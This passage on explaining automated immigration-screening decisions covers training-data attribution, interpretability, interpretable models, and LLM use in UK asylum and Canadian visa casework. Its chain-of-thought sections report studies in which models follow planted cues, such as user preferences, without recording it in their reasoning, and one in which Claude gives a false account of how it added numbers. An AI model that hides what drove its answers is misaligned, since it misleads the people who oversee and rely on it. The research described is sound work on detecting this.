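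The score also doesn't measure whether the predicted effects are the right size. A method that always predicted half the true effect would rank the subsets perfectly and score 1, yet X's flag depends on whether the fall is 15 points or 30. Ilyas and Engstrom report that MAGIC's predictions were roughly the right size in their tests, while TRAK's and EK-FAC's were off by more than an order of magnitude. The safe procedure is to use an estimate to look for suspicious groups, then retrain without the group that matters. Retraining a small screening model without 25 records takes little compute.

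### When retraining changes the score by itself

Model 1 comes out the same every time it is trained, but a neural network usually doesn't, because the software randomly picks its starting values and the order of the records. X's score may therefore change even if nobody removes anything. This randomness also affects estimates of influence. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on handwritten digits in two orders that differed only in which of two images of a "1" came first. Existing methods gave the same image a high influence when it came early in training and a much lower one when it came later.

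Mlodozeniec and colleagues show that it can take hundreds of retrainings to average out this noise. They trained small networks to predict the strength of concrete from eight features, leaving out one record at a time. The correlation between the predicted effect of removing a record and the effect seen in individual retrained networks was close to zero. It approached 90% when they averaged the retrained networks over hundreds of random seeds. Leave-one-out retraining was a sound method, but the effect of one record was tiny compared with the noise.

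The visa office would have the same difficulty if it used a network. Suppose X's score varied between retrainings with a standard deviation of 3 points. The difference between the average score from $R$ retrainings with a record and $R$ without it would have an uncertainty of $3\sqrt{2/R}$ points. The office would need 200 retrainings with the record and 200 without it to reduce that uncertainty to 0.3 points, half the effect of a single refusal. The officer's 25 records together move the score by 30 points, so one retraining with them and one without would probably reveal the effect. Groups are therefore easier to study than single records, provided somebody knows which group to try.

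Vary and colleagues measured the noise on three standard tasks with half the training data removed. They divided the variance in output across retrainings on the same records by the variance from using different records. The median ratio was 3.43 for an image classifier on CIFAR-10, 0.19 for the language model BERT on QNLI (pairs of questions and sentences), and 0.39 for GPT-2 on WikiText-2 (encyclopedia text). The image classifier started from random parameters each time, while the language models started from fixed, pretrained ones, which may account for much of the gap.

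Noise lowers the score of even a perfect attribution method. If $\lambda$ is the noise ratio, $R$ is the number of retrainings per subset and $\rho$ is the correlation with the noise-free outputs, the tester will observe on average:

$$\rho_R = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda / R}}$$

This applies to ordinary (Pearson) correlation, but rank correlation behaves similarly. With $\rho = 1$, $\lambda = 3.43$ and one retraining per subset, the ceiling is $1/\sqrt{4.43}$, or about 0.48. It rises to 0.77 with five retrainings and 0.92 with twenty. On QNLI, where the noise is low, the ceiling is 0.92 with a single retraining. So a score of 0.4 could come from a mediocre method or a nearly perfect one, depending on the noise. Vary and colleagues estimate the noise from as few as two retrainings per subset and correct for it, which takes much less computation than averaging over many retrainings.

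Ilyas and Engstrom eliminate the noise by holding the starting values and the order of the records fixed. They then ask how this particular model would have turned out without certain records, whereas averaging shows what the training procedure tends to produce. As with feature attributions, X needs the answer about the model that made the decision, but a manager deciding whether to exclude the officer's cases from the next model needs the average.

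Two records can have the same average influence on a model and still differ in ways that matter. Panda and colleagues imagine two suspect records. Deleting the first always improves accuracy by 0.1%, and deleting the second improves it by 1% but only in one retraining out of ten. Deleting the first is better for someone who will retrain once, and deleting the second is better for someone who will retrain many times and keep the best model. In the concrete data, Mlodozeniec and colleagues also ranked random groups of records in two ways, by how far their removal shifted the average output and by how much it increased the spread between retrainings. Only 8% of the groups in the top tenth of one ranking were also in the top tenth of the other. A record that hardly moves an applicant's average score could therefore still affect how much that score depends on the seed.

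### Tables and trees

Most of this evidence comes from images and text. The flower and concrete datasets are tables, like visa records, but both are small, and the models trained on them were neural networks. Boosted trees are closer than neural networks are to the tree that the Canadian immigration department uses.

*Finding Influential Training Samples for Gradient Boosted Decision Trees* (2018) adapted influence functions to such models. One of its methods, LeafRefit, keeps the questions in every tree and recalculates only the values at the ends of the branches. If the visa office had trained a decision tree, LeafRefit would correctly calculate that X scores 40 without the officer's cases. It would not show that, in a new tree trained without those cases, the question about previous refusals would be unnecessary for people from city C because both answers would lead to the same score.

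In *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees*, Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) tested a wider range of methods. Their own method, BoostIn, performed as well as or better than existing ones and ran about 10,000 times faster. They also found that leave-one-out retraining consistently identified the single most influential record but did poorly at finding the most influential set. Even exact single-record results are therefore a poor guide to groups in a common type of screening model, which is the best evidence that the officer problem extends beyond an invented table.

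Some newer methods score groups of records directly. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) measures how much more uncertain a prediction becomes when a set of records is missing. This discourages choosing 25 records that all carry the same information, which is useful for picking a varied set of examples. It is less useful for X, because the officer's 25 refusals repeat almost the same information and matter because there are so many of them.

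Researchers have also begun to work on tabular foundation models, which *TICDA* (2026) covers. These networks learn in advance from large numbers of tables, often artificial ones, and take an office's past cases as part of the input when scoring a new one. Leaving out an old case therefore requires only another run, without retraining. But some of the model's behaviour comes from the earlier tables, which contain none of the office's files. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) covers tracing behaviour back to that artificial data.

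### Records the office has to keep

Every method needs the training records in the form the model received them, with their labels. Most need more:

| Method | What else the office must have kept |
|---|---|
| Retraining without a record or group | Training code, software versions and settings |
| Influence functions | The finished model's parameters and its loss function |
| Unrolled differentiation, MAGIC | Starting values, the order of the records, and enough saved states to replay the run |
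| TRAK | Several trained models and a compressed gradient for every record |
| LeafRefit | The fitted trees and the settings that produced them |

Storage can be a serious burden for large language models. Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, report that an earlier method took 211 seconds to trace a batch of 1,000 queries through 233,000 training examples, and spent 96% of that time loading stored gradients. Their more compact format cut the total to 7 seconds, and they have used it on a model with 70 billion parameters. A screening model with a few hundred features is far smaller, so an agency could hardly cite storage as a reason for keeping nothing.

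Deleted files are harder to work around. If the visa office destroyed all 1,000 files after training, Model 1's four numbers would survive, but nobody could recalculate them with the officer's cases left out. If it destroyed only the older half, an investigator could retrain on the rest, but the result would describe a model the office never used. The investigator would at least have to check that the retrained model still gave X a similar score before removing anyone's cases from the training data.

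A learned pattern may be impossible to trace, even when every training record survives, if information about where the records came from is missing. The table used to train Model 1 has columns for previous refusals, city, agent and outcome, but none for the deciding officer. Investigators need to link each row to its case file, but builders often remove identifiers before training. The office also has to know which cases it left out from the start. The builders of the Canadian visitor visa model under-sampled approvals, which can raise a model's scores. Removing training records would not reveal this effect, so an investigator would have to put the discarded approvals back to measure it.

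Privacy limits who can see the results. The records behind X's score are 50 other people's visa applications, so the office can't simply enclose them with a letter. An auditor could run the trace in confidence and tell X what it found about the group. Privacy protection may also weaken the trace itself. Panda and colleagues define a record's influence by how easily an observer could tell, from the model's behaviour, whether training included it. Membership inference attacks use the same difference in behaviour to try to discover whether a certain person's data went into a model. Differential privacy defends against these attacks by limiting the effect any one record can have during training. A search for single influential records would therefore find little in a model trained this way, though the guarantee weakens for larger groups and the officer's 25 cases might still show up.

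### Why the officer refused

Suppose the visa office kept all its records and the auditor proves that the officer's cases raised X's score from 40 to 70. Retraining without those cases gives 40 whether the officer was harsher than the others, was following a manager's orders, or specialised in fraud and was sent every file with a doubtful bank statement while colleagues kept the sound ones. In the last case, the 40 would be misleadingly low, because it would come only from files that had already passed a first check.

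To tell these explanations apart, the auditor has to look beyond the model: find out how the office assigned the cases, read the 25 files, and verify the documents in them. Having several other officers review copies of the files without seeing the original decisions would also help. If they also refused most of the cases, the first officer's severity would be an unlikely explanation, and the auditor could look for the reason in the files.

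## Looking inside the model and asking it for its reasons

Most of the tests so far change an applicant's file or the training records and see what happens to the score. These tests are almost enough for Model 1, because it contains only four numbers. A model that reads a whole cover letter or interview transcript is harder to test this way, since there may be no column called "city" to change. Researchers can instead study the calculations between the input and the output, and if the system is a language model, anyone can ask it why it gave its answer.

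### Finding a concept and removing it

A neural network converts its input into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what those numbers stand for and how the network combines them.

A concept often corresponds to a direction in the activations. Suppose the visa office uses a network that reads cover letters. A researcher runs letters from city C and letters from elsewhere through the network, averages the activations $h$ for each set, and subtracts:

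$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{city C}} - \bar{h}_{\text{elsewhere}}$$

If $v$ reliably separates new letters from the two places, the network carries information about the city. The score may not depend on that information, just as Model 1 ignores the agent column in the office's table. To find out, the researcher subtracts $v$ from X's activations halfway through the calculation and lets the network finish. If X's score falls from 70 to about 30, the network relies on something that lies along $v$. But that could be the agent, because everyone whose letter came from city C used agent A, so the two sets of letters differ in both city and agent. To separate the two, the researcher would need letters from people like Y, who lives in city C but applied without the agent.

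A direction describes only one point in the calculation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that many behaviours arise from components that act together across layers. Researchers describe these interactions as a circuit, a graph of which parts of the network affect which others. In the 1990s, before this term was in use, researchers had already redrawn networks in a more readable form. They sorted the activations of networks that read a sentence step by step into a set of states, and described each network as a machine that moves between them.

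### Tracing one answer

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by their employer, Anthropic. In one prompt, they asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered Austin.

The researchers first trained a more readable network to stand in for parts of the original. Each of its units tends to respond to one recognisable concept, such as Texas. They then ran the prompt, calculated how strongly each active unit affected the others and the answer, discarded the weak connections, and grouped related units by hand. In the resulting graph, units for Dallas activated units for Texas, which combined with units for capital cities to produce "Austin". Another path led from Dallas to Austin without going through Texas.

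The graph was only a hypothesis, because the stand-in doesn't match the original model exactly. So the researchers tested it in the original model by suppressing the activity that represented Texas and putting in activity that represented California. The model then answered Sacramento. This is much better evidence that the model used its representation of Texas than the activity of the Texas units alone, since many units are active during any answer and some of them don't affect it.

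Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs captured only part of what the model did. They chose the prompts and judged the results themselves, so the figure is a poor guide to how often the method would work on visa letters. If it did work at that rate, an office could give about one applicant in four a tested account of the score and would have nothing useful for the rest.

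### Several circuits for the same flags

Suppose the office trains a small two-part network that flags the same people as Model 1. One part switches on when a file shows both a previous refusal and city C. The other gives one mark for the refusal and one for the city, and switches on when the total reaches two. The network flags a file if either part is on.

A researcher who looks for the smallest circuit that reproduces the flags could find either part. Both match the network on every possible combination of refusal and city, so testing altered files cannot show which account is right. But X would hear a different explanation depending on which part the researcher found, either that the combination itself is suspicious or that any two marks are too many.

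Statisticians call an explanation identifiable if the evidence can single it out from its rivals. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable. They trained networks on simple logical functions and kept the networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. In every case, more than one explanation passed their tests. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. When they started with candidate algorithms and searched the network for each one, several algorithms fitted, and the same algorithm fitted different parts of the network. This resembles model multiplicity, but it occurs within one model, so an office can't avoid it by explaining only the model it uses.

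Nobody can list every candidate explanation for a large network, so it is hard to know how serious the problem is there. One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it predicts what the network will do and lets people control it. Both accounts of the visa network correctly predict that X would avoid the flag without the refusal or with another city, which is all that somebody planning a new application needs to know. But neither account gives engineers much control, because switching off only one part leaves every flag in place.

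That failure suggests a stricter test, which is to switch off the proposed circuit and see whether the behaviour disappears. In the visa network it doesn't, so the researcher knows to keep looking and will eventually find both parts. Méloux and colleagues refer to a framework that requires several complementary checks of this sort. Some of the variety may also be harmless, as the title of *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) suggests. If the network contained two copies of the same part, a search could return either, and X would get the same explanation from both.

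Circuits can also differ because the network itself handles cases differently. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) argues that the usual procedure, which returns one circuit per task, wrongly assumes that the network processes every example the same way. In its tests, circuits found on different variants of one task could overlap very little, and a circuit found on one variant could do badly at reproducing the model's behaviour on another. The paper proposes grouping examples by how the network computes them before looking for circuits, and treats the groups as hypotheses that need testing. An accurate account of how a network handles most applicants may therefore still be wrong about X's file.

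### What the inside view adds

Internal analysis is probably most useful for finding out whether a network has reconstructed a fact that the office tried to withhold from it. Suppose the office deletes every mention of the city from the letters, but the network infers the city from agent A's stock phrases. Nobody can now test the network by changing the city in X's letter, and testing it by changing phrases would require guessing which ones matter. A researcher can still look inside the network for the direction that separates city C from elsewhere, remove it, and measure how far the scores fall.

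This requires access to the activations, which an office that rents a language model from a company usually doesn't have. It also doesn't settle whether anyone should use the pattern. Model 1 has no hidden parts, but its four numbers still don't show why officers refused so many people from city C. A perfect circuit diagram would only make a network as transparent as Model 1. Retraining, or an estimate from influence functions, can connect the pattern to old records, but whether acting on the pattern is fair depends on facts about the applicants and the office.

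### Asking the model why

A language model will give a reason for almost anything when asked. Lindsey and colleagues compared one such reason with the calculation behind it. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one route through the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model said it had carried the one, as schools teach, which was not how it had reached the answer. It generated this explanation as new text, probably drawing more on the many descriptions of addition in its training data than on anything that had happened inside the network.

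Many newer models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This could be a better record of their reasons, since the answer comes after it and may depend on it. To check, researchers plant a cue in the question. In a typical version, used in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), the model first answers a multiple-choice question. The researchers then ask it again with an added line saying that a Stanford professor favours an option, picked at random from those the model hadn't chosen. If the model switches to that option, the line probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions it.

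Estimates of how often models disclose their reasons depend heavily on the scoring method, so a single figure means little without it. *Lie to Me* (2026) used two automatic classifiers to judge whether reasoning acknowledged the hint. The rate was 69.7% with a language model as judge and 82.6% with a classifier that combined text patterns with a smaller model. For hints that appealed to the user's own opinion, the two differed by 43 percentage points. Some comparisons within the experiment are more informative. Hints that applied social pressure went unacknowledged more often than hints that involved breaking a rule. The reasoning also often showed awareness of a hint that the final answer left out, so an office that files only the final answer would lose that information.

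*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, August 2026) reports a larger test. The researchers gave 15 models with downloadable weights 5,000 prompts containing a cue to the user's preference and 100 prompts without a cue. In one scenario, a county board is voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees, and the cue shows whether the user is liberal or conservative. The cue appeared either in the user's message or in a document returned by a software tool. It was either a plain summary of the user's views or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer them. The researchers counted only cases in which the model took a stance with the cue but did not commit to one without it.

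They asked for more than a mention of the cue. The reasoning had to record a decision to tailor the answer to it. If $f$ is the share of answers that follow the cue and $r$ is the share of those with such a record, then the share of all cases in which the answer follows the cue without a record is:

$$u = f\,(1 - r)$$

For example, if $f = 0.5$ and $r = 0.4$, $u$ is 0.3. In the experiment, $f$ was between 0.43 and 0.58, depending on where the cue was and how plainly it was stated. For all 15 models, the reasoning recorded the decision less often when the cue came from a retrieved document, even though the wording was identical. The difference ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points across models. For every model, the reasoning also recorded the decision less often when the cue was given as raw material than as a plain summary.

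Instructions didn't reliably fix this. Telling models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap between messages and documents by at most 7 points. Asking them to name their sources narrowed the gap for seven models, but in the Qwen 3.5 family this was mostly because the models acknowledged cues in the user's message less often in their reasoning.

$u$ needs careful interpretation because every scenario appears equally often with each of two opposing preferences. A model that ignored the cue and picked a side would still match it some of the time, with nothing to disclose. The comparison between messages and documents is more reliable, though it could also partly reflect documents having less influence. It is still worrying for casework, where nearly everything the model reads about a person comes from documents. However, the cues in this experiment were the user's preferences,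 and a cue such as an applicant's city might give different results.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) covers personal characteristics more directly. It looks for facts that significantly change a model's decisions but appear in less than 30% of its written reasoning. In a comparison with an earlier study of bias, it found six significant effects in English, and four of them fell below that threshold. They favoured Black and African American people over white people, Muslims over Jews, and people with female names. There was one such effect in Arabic and none in Russian.

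*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that not every omission makes the reasoning a false account. Reasoning can mention a cue in a final check without having used it, or reflect a cue's effect without naming it. Suppose a model reads that X lives in city C, writes "the supporting documents may be unreliable", and then recommends a closer check. If that sentence led to the recommendation, the reasoning describes part of the process correctly. This is a fair defence of chains of thought as a research tool, but it helps X very little, because X asked about the city.

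### Ten thousand pairs of immigrants

Mao and Zhao (2025), in *Digital Gatekeepers*, compared what language models wrote about immigration decisions with what they chose. They generated 10,000 random pairs of fictional applicants, told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as an American immigration officer, and asked which applicant in each pair was better for admission. The profiles varied in nine respects: gender, education, language, country of origin, profession, job experience, employment plans, reason for applying and earlier trips to the United States. The design came from a 2015 experiment in which human participants played the same role, so the models' choices could be compared with people's.

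Because the profiles were random, a standard choice model can estimate the effect of each fact with the others held fixed. If two applicants differ in only one respect, and that respect has coefficient $\beta$, the probability of choosing the one who has it is $1/(1+e^{-\beta})$. Mao and Zhao's coefficients give these shares:

| Applicant chosen over an otherwise identical one | Human participants | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
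|---|---|---|---|
| Woman over man | 53% | 58% | 63% |
| Job contract over a plan to look for work | 65% | 91% | 99% |
| Doctor over janitor | 68% | 88% | 94% |
| German over Indian | 55% | 61% | 57% |
| Pole over Indian | 53% | 58% | 58% |
| Iraqi over Indian | 35% | 48% | 59% |

In separate interviews through a chat window, Mao and Zhao asked the models about their priorities. GPT-3.5 answered that gender should not influence immigration decisions and that choosing by gender would be discrimination. Yet both models favoured women more strongly than the human participants did.

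The mismatch on nationality went the other way, with more bias in the interviews than in the choices. The models wrote that applicants from Iraq, Sudan and Somalia might need additional security checks, and they rated Germany and France above Poland. An official who read only the interviews would expect Iraqis to do badly, but GPT-4 chose the Iraqi over an otherwise identical Indian more often than not, and Poles did about as well as Germans. Mao and Zhao conclude that the models hold stereotypes about nationality, but the interviews support this better than the choices do.

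Both models treated some facts far more rigidly than people did. GPT-4 almost always rejected anyone who had once entered the country without authorisation, while GPT-3.5 and the human participants were only about a third less likely to choose such a person. In one choice between two applicants, GPT-3.5 picked the one with fluent English and more work experience, while GPT-4 rejected that applicant because of an earlier unauthorised entry, and both models gave sensible reasons.

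The prompts for the 10,000 choices demanded a one-word reply, so this experiment doesn't test reasoning written alongside a decision. Both models are also several generations old. Mao and Zhao see potential in such models partly because the models' choices resemble those of the human participants. But the participants were playing the role of officers, and agreeing with them doesn't show that a choice was correct. The method is now more useful than the results, because any office that uses a language model in its decisions could test its own model with the same kind of random pairs, without relying on what the model writes about itself.

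### Summaries between the file and the officer

The documented uses in immigration work mostly involve writing summaries. The British Home Office has one tool that condenses transcripts of asylum interviews, which can run to 50 pages or more, and another that answers questions about conditions in the applicant's country. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026) reports that both use OpenAI's GPT-4o. A legal opinion reported by EIN, an immigration law website, stresses that both tools create new text for the decision-maker rather than just indexing existing text. A summary therefore affects which facts an officer notices, even though it contains no score or recommendation.

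The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that officials with AI summaries spent 23 minutes (32%) less on average reviewing transcripts, and that the quality of decisions didn't appear to change. But specialists had read every summary first and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete, so the result on quality applies to checked summaries. Without that check, and at the same error rate, about one summary in eleven would reach an official with something wrong or missing. The designers also left out references to the transcript to keep the tool simple, so an official who doubted a sentence in a summary had to search for its source.

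The summarisation tool went into operation in April 2026. That month, the responsible minister said in a parliamentary answer that officials must read all the evidence before deciding a claim (Norris, 2026, *Asylum*). Alsherif and Deen reply that nobody requires officials to check the summary against the transcript. They add that applicants aren't told that the Home Office used the tool and can't see or correct the summary, and that the Home Office has refused to release the prompt, the standing instruction given to the model for writing summaries. Without the prompt, outsiders can't run the most useful test, which is to change one fact in a transcript, generate several new summaries, and see what else changes. In October 2026, after further criticism, the Home Office repeated that trained specialists make the decisions and said it planned to publish updated results on its tools (UA.News,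 *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office*).

Staff have also used AI tools that nobody approved for the purpose. *An inspection of asylum casework*, published in 2026, reports that inspectors found evidence of Copilot and ChatGPT in asylum decision letters and interviews. The Home Office doesn't permit Copilot for this work, and managers said they had dealt with these cases. Of the 252 decision-makers the inspectors surveyed, 38 said they had used AI tools other than the two official ones for interviews or decisions.

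Appeal judges are allowed to use a restricted version of Copilot for case outlines and summaries, but not for analysis. Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* adds that they may also ask it whether a draft decision covers all the evidence and arguments. This could catch omissions, but it could also make a decision look more thorough than the thinking behind it, if a judge adds a paragraph on a point that played no part in the outcome.

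### A refusal that listed the wrong job

In February 2026 the Canadian immigration department refused permanent residence to Kémy Adé, a French health researcher at McMaster University with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing. One reason given in the refusal letter was that her duties did not match the work experience she claimed. *When AI gets it wrong* (Powell, 2026) reports that the letter then described duties such as wiring control circuits and building robot panels, which Adé had never performed or mentioned in her application.

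The Toronto Star broke the story on 24 March. According to a disclaimer in the letter, generative AI had helped process the application. The disclaimer added that an officer had verified all generated content and that the AI had not made or recommended the decision, according to the Star's report as quoted by haroldbasset in *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*. The Star believed it was the first refusal in which the department had openly mentioned generative AI. The department replied that a human officer had made the decision and that generative AI had played no role in it, according to Peoples Gazette's *Canada rejects Nigerian’s permanent residence application* (2026). Adé's lawyer asked for reconsideration, and the department reopened the file.

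The department's other statements make the reply harder to interpret. IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026), the briefing for the minister dated 12 February, rules out generative AI "in support of decision-making on client applications", but a few lines later lists creating summaries among the department's uses of generative AI. The department also told Jagannathan that officers may not use such tools when deciding an application. Yet in Global News' *Immigration lawyers say automation is partly driving a massive Federal Court backlog*, the minister's press secretary said that AI generates summaries for officers and plays no role in decision-making. When a senator asked in April about invented facts, the government's representative first answered that AI sorts the files and then that it does not triage people, according to the Senate of Canada's *Question Period* (2026).

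These statements can all be true only if "decision-making" means the final choice and excludes everything the officer reads beforehand. Under that definition, an officer could refuse an applicant because of a false sentence in a generated summary, and the department could still say that AI had no role in the decision. That may accurately describe who signed the letter, but it is a misleading explanation of why Adé was refused.

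Nobody has proven that a language model invented the duties. Adé's lawyer believes one did, and the disclaimer makes this plausible, but an officer could also have pasted in text from another person's file. In a similar Canadian case, a federal judge overturned a decision to remove a man's refugee status in November 2026 because the decision quoted a court ruling that does not exist. That looks like a typical language model error, but *Adjudicator relied on ‘phantom’ citation to remove refugee status* (Mach, 2026) reports that the man's own lawyer thought carelessness was more likely. To establish where the duties in Adé's case came from, an investigator would need the generated text, the prompt and documents that produced it, and a record of what the officer opened.

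Adé could at least see that something had gone wrong, because the letter listed the duties. In the Canadian Press report carried by Global News, immigration lawyer Jacqueline Bonisteel said that most refusals now contain little more than stock sentences. She blames automation, but the department disputes this. If Adé's letter had said only that her experience did not meet the requirements, she would have had no reason to suspect that the officer was reading about a different job.

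## Using a model simple enough to read

Explaining an unreadable model is hard enough that an office might do better to train a readable one. The best-known argument for this is Rudin's (2018) *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, calls a model a "black box" if it is secret or too complicated for people to understand, and thinks officials should avoid both kinds for decisions like bail and parole. A readable model is its own explanation, so nobody has to check whether a separate explanation describes it accurately.

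The argument is mainly against a common kind of post-hoc explanation, in which a second, simpler model imitates the first. If the imitation always gave the same output as the original, the office could use it instead, so if the office still needs the original, the imitation must be wrong in some cases. An imitation that agrees with the original 90% of the time gives one person in ten a false account, and nobody knows which people received one.

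Even an imitation that gets the outputs right may use the wrong features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica used a simple model that included race to approximate COMPAS's scores, and accused COMPAS of relying on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only facts such as age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. Similarly, Model 2 gives all 1,000 old files the right score, but anyone who used it to explain Model 1 would wrongly tell X that the agent was the reason.

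This argument doesn't apply to every post-hoc explanation. "Without the previous refusal, we would not have flagged you" is exactly true of X's file under Model 1, and it could also be exactly true of a network with a million weights. The sentence describes the effect of one change to one file and doesn't imitate the whole model.

Rudin also worries about typing errors in models with many inputs. COMPAS needs more than 130 items about each person. If clerks get 1% of the items wrong, about 73% of the files will contain at least one error, compared with 3% for a model that uses three items.

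### Trees, additive models and scoring tables

Model 1 is easy to write as a decision tree. The question "city C?" splits the old files into groups with refusal rates of 47.5% and 15%, while "previous refusal?" gives 38% and 16%. The city question separates refusals from approvals better, so it comes first. X's route through the tree is "city C, previous refusal, score 70", which explains the score completely and exactly. With only the first question, the tree would be simpler, but nobody would reach the threshold of 50.

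An additive model gives points for each feature separately and adds them up:

$$s(x) = b + \sum_j f_j(x_j)$$

Here $b$ is a starting value, and each $f_j$ is a curve that the office can print as a graph, showing for example how the points for savings change as savings rise. The additive model with the best least-squares fit to the 1,000 old files starts at 9.5 and adds 22 points for a previous refusal and 32.5 for city C. X scores 64. The model can't reproduce the 10 extra points that Model 1 gives for having both features, but the effect of one feature no longer depends on the other. Correcting a wrongly recorded refusal lowers anyone's score by 22 points, so nobody has to decide how to divide a bonus. The office can restore the bonus by adding a separate term for that pair of features, and the model then matches Model 1.

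A scoring table is an additive model with a few round numbers that a clerk can add up by hand. The points systems that Singh and Castillo built for Catalan prisons work similarly. The visa office could give one point for a previous refusal and one for city C, and flag anyone with two.

| Old files | Number | Tree | Additive model | Scoring table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refusal, another city | 600 | 10 | 9.5 | 0 |
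| Previous refusal, another city | 200 | 30 | 31.5 | 1 |
| No refusal, city C | 150 | 40 | 42 | 1 |
| Previous refusal, city C | 50 | 70 | 64 | 2 |

With thresholds of 50 for the tree and the additive model and 2 for the scoring table, all three flag the same 50 files, so the simpler models lose no accuracy. That could change if the office hired more staff and lowered the threshold of 50 to 35. The tree and the additive model would then flag the 200 people from city C. The scoring table can't flag only that group, because 150 of them have one point, the same as the 200 people elsewhere with a previous refusal. The office would have to flag all 400 people or keep flagging only 50.

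### How much accuracy a readable model loses

Rudin reports that for data in tables with meaningful columns, complex models such as neural networks and boosted trees are often no more accurate than much simpler ones. CORELS, an algorithm that searches for short lists of if-then rules, produced three rules about age and past crimes that predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on a fixed dataset. The team gained more by reading its models to find and correct errors and false assumptions in the data. Its most accurate models had few features.

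Rudin also criticises a chart from DARPA, the American defence research agency, that shows accuracy falling as models become easier to explain. The chart has no numbers on its axes and is not based on data.

These results are good evidence that a readable model can be as accurate as a complex one, but weaker evidence that it usually is. If reoffending is hard to predict by any method, the tie with COMPAS may only mean that a more complex model couldn't improve accuracy much. Both comparisons predate tabular foundation models, so they can't show how three rules would compare with the best models of 2026. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains for images, and an office that wants to score cover letters should probably expect the same for text.

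An office can measure how much accuracy it would lose with a simple model by training both a simple and a complex one on its own files and testing them on the same held-back records. It should repeat the training with several random seeds, so that it doesn't mistake noise for a difference. Then it has to decide how much any extra accuracy matters, because a model that predicts officers' decisions one percentage point better may be no better at judging applicants.

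Rudin thinks the hardest obstacle is commercial, because a company that charges for each prediction can't make much money from three rules anyone can copy. This obstacle matters less to an agency that employs its own model builders, as Canada's immigration department does.

### The complexity gap theorem

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, gives a mathematical version of the claim that explanations must be wrong. The complexity $K(f)$ of a model $f$ is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that produces the same outputs. An explanation $g$ is a simpler function that also gives an output for every input. The complexity gap theorem is:

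$$K(g) < K(f) - c \;\Rightarrow\; g(x) \neq f(x) \text{ for at least one input } x$$

The constant $c$ depends only on the programming language. To prove the theorem, suppose the explanation matched the model on every input. The explanation's short program would then also compute the model, so the model's shortest program could be no longer than the explanation's, which contradicts the starting assumption.

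In the visa office's files, Model 1 flags people with a previous refusal who live in city C. The explanation "We flag people from city C" is simpler but wrong for 150 of the past applicants, and "We flag people with a previous refusal" is wrong for 200. "We flag nobody" is simpler still and agrees with Model 1 on 95% of the files, but it is wrong for all 50 people who would want to know why the office flagged them. A high average rate of agreement is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is right for the people who need it.

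The theorem guarantees only one wrong input, which could be a combination of facts no real applicant would have. Complexity here, $K$, is the length of the shortest program that computes a model's outputs, not the number of parts in the model. The two-part network that flags the same people as Model 1 could contain thousands of redundant weights, and "previous refusal and city C" would still describe its flags perfectly. So a very large model can have a short, exact explanation. However, no general procedure can calculate $K$, so an office usually can't prove that its model is too complex for such an explanation.

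An explanation of one person's score only has to be right for that file and others like it. Rao proves that narrowing the range of cases never makes the best explanation of a given complexity less accurate, and that a single number is enough if the score hardly varies within the range. Rao also claims a stronger result, that a local explanation needs only slightly more complexity as the range widens. The proof seems to have a gap, because it uses a program that returns the right value for each small region but doesn't count the space needed to store those values. So an explanation that is right for X's exact circumstances may be wrong for somebody slightly different.

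Rao concludes that no regulation can secure unlimited AI capabilities, explanations people can understand and negligible error together. The theorem supports this if "negligible" means zero. It doesn't show that the error must be large, because the guaranteed error is only the smallest possible difference between two outputs. Still, a regulator who demands that an agency explain a very complex model both fully and simply may be asking for the impossible. The regulator can limit the model's complexity, specify how much error an explanation may contain, or drop the requirement that people be able to understand the explanation. Rao also suggests setting different requirements for different purposes, each with its own range of cases and permitted error. X is asking for much less than a full account of the model, so an office couldn't cite the theorem to justify leaving X's question unanswered.

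### Canada's visitor visa model

Canada's immigration department, IRCC, has limited its models' complexity, keeping a decision tree for visitor visas because it was easier to explain. According to Das and colleagues, reviewers from the National Research Council, a federal research body, proposed random forests, support vector machines and neural networks as alternatives in 2018. Only a comparison on IRCC's own files could show how much accuracy, if any, the department lost by keeping the decision tree.

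*Fair Process* (Tao, 2025), a law thesis that draws on internal documents obtained through access-to-information requests, describes the model in more detail. Rules written by officers first remove certain applications. The tree, which IRCC trained on about three years of past decisions, then sorts the rest into three tiers. Tier 1 is for routine applications and has a 99% approval threshold, and the system approves eligibility for these applications automatically. Tier 3 in the model for China was built around a 40% refusal rate. Tier 2 contains the applications that fit neither of the other tiers.

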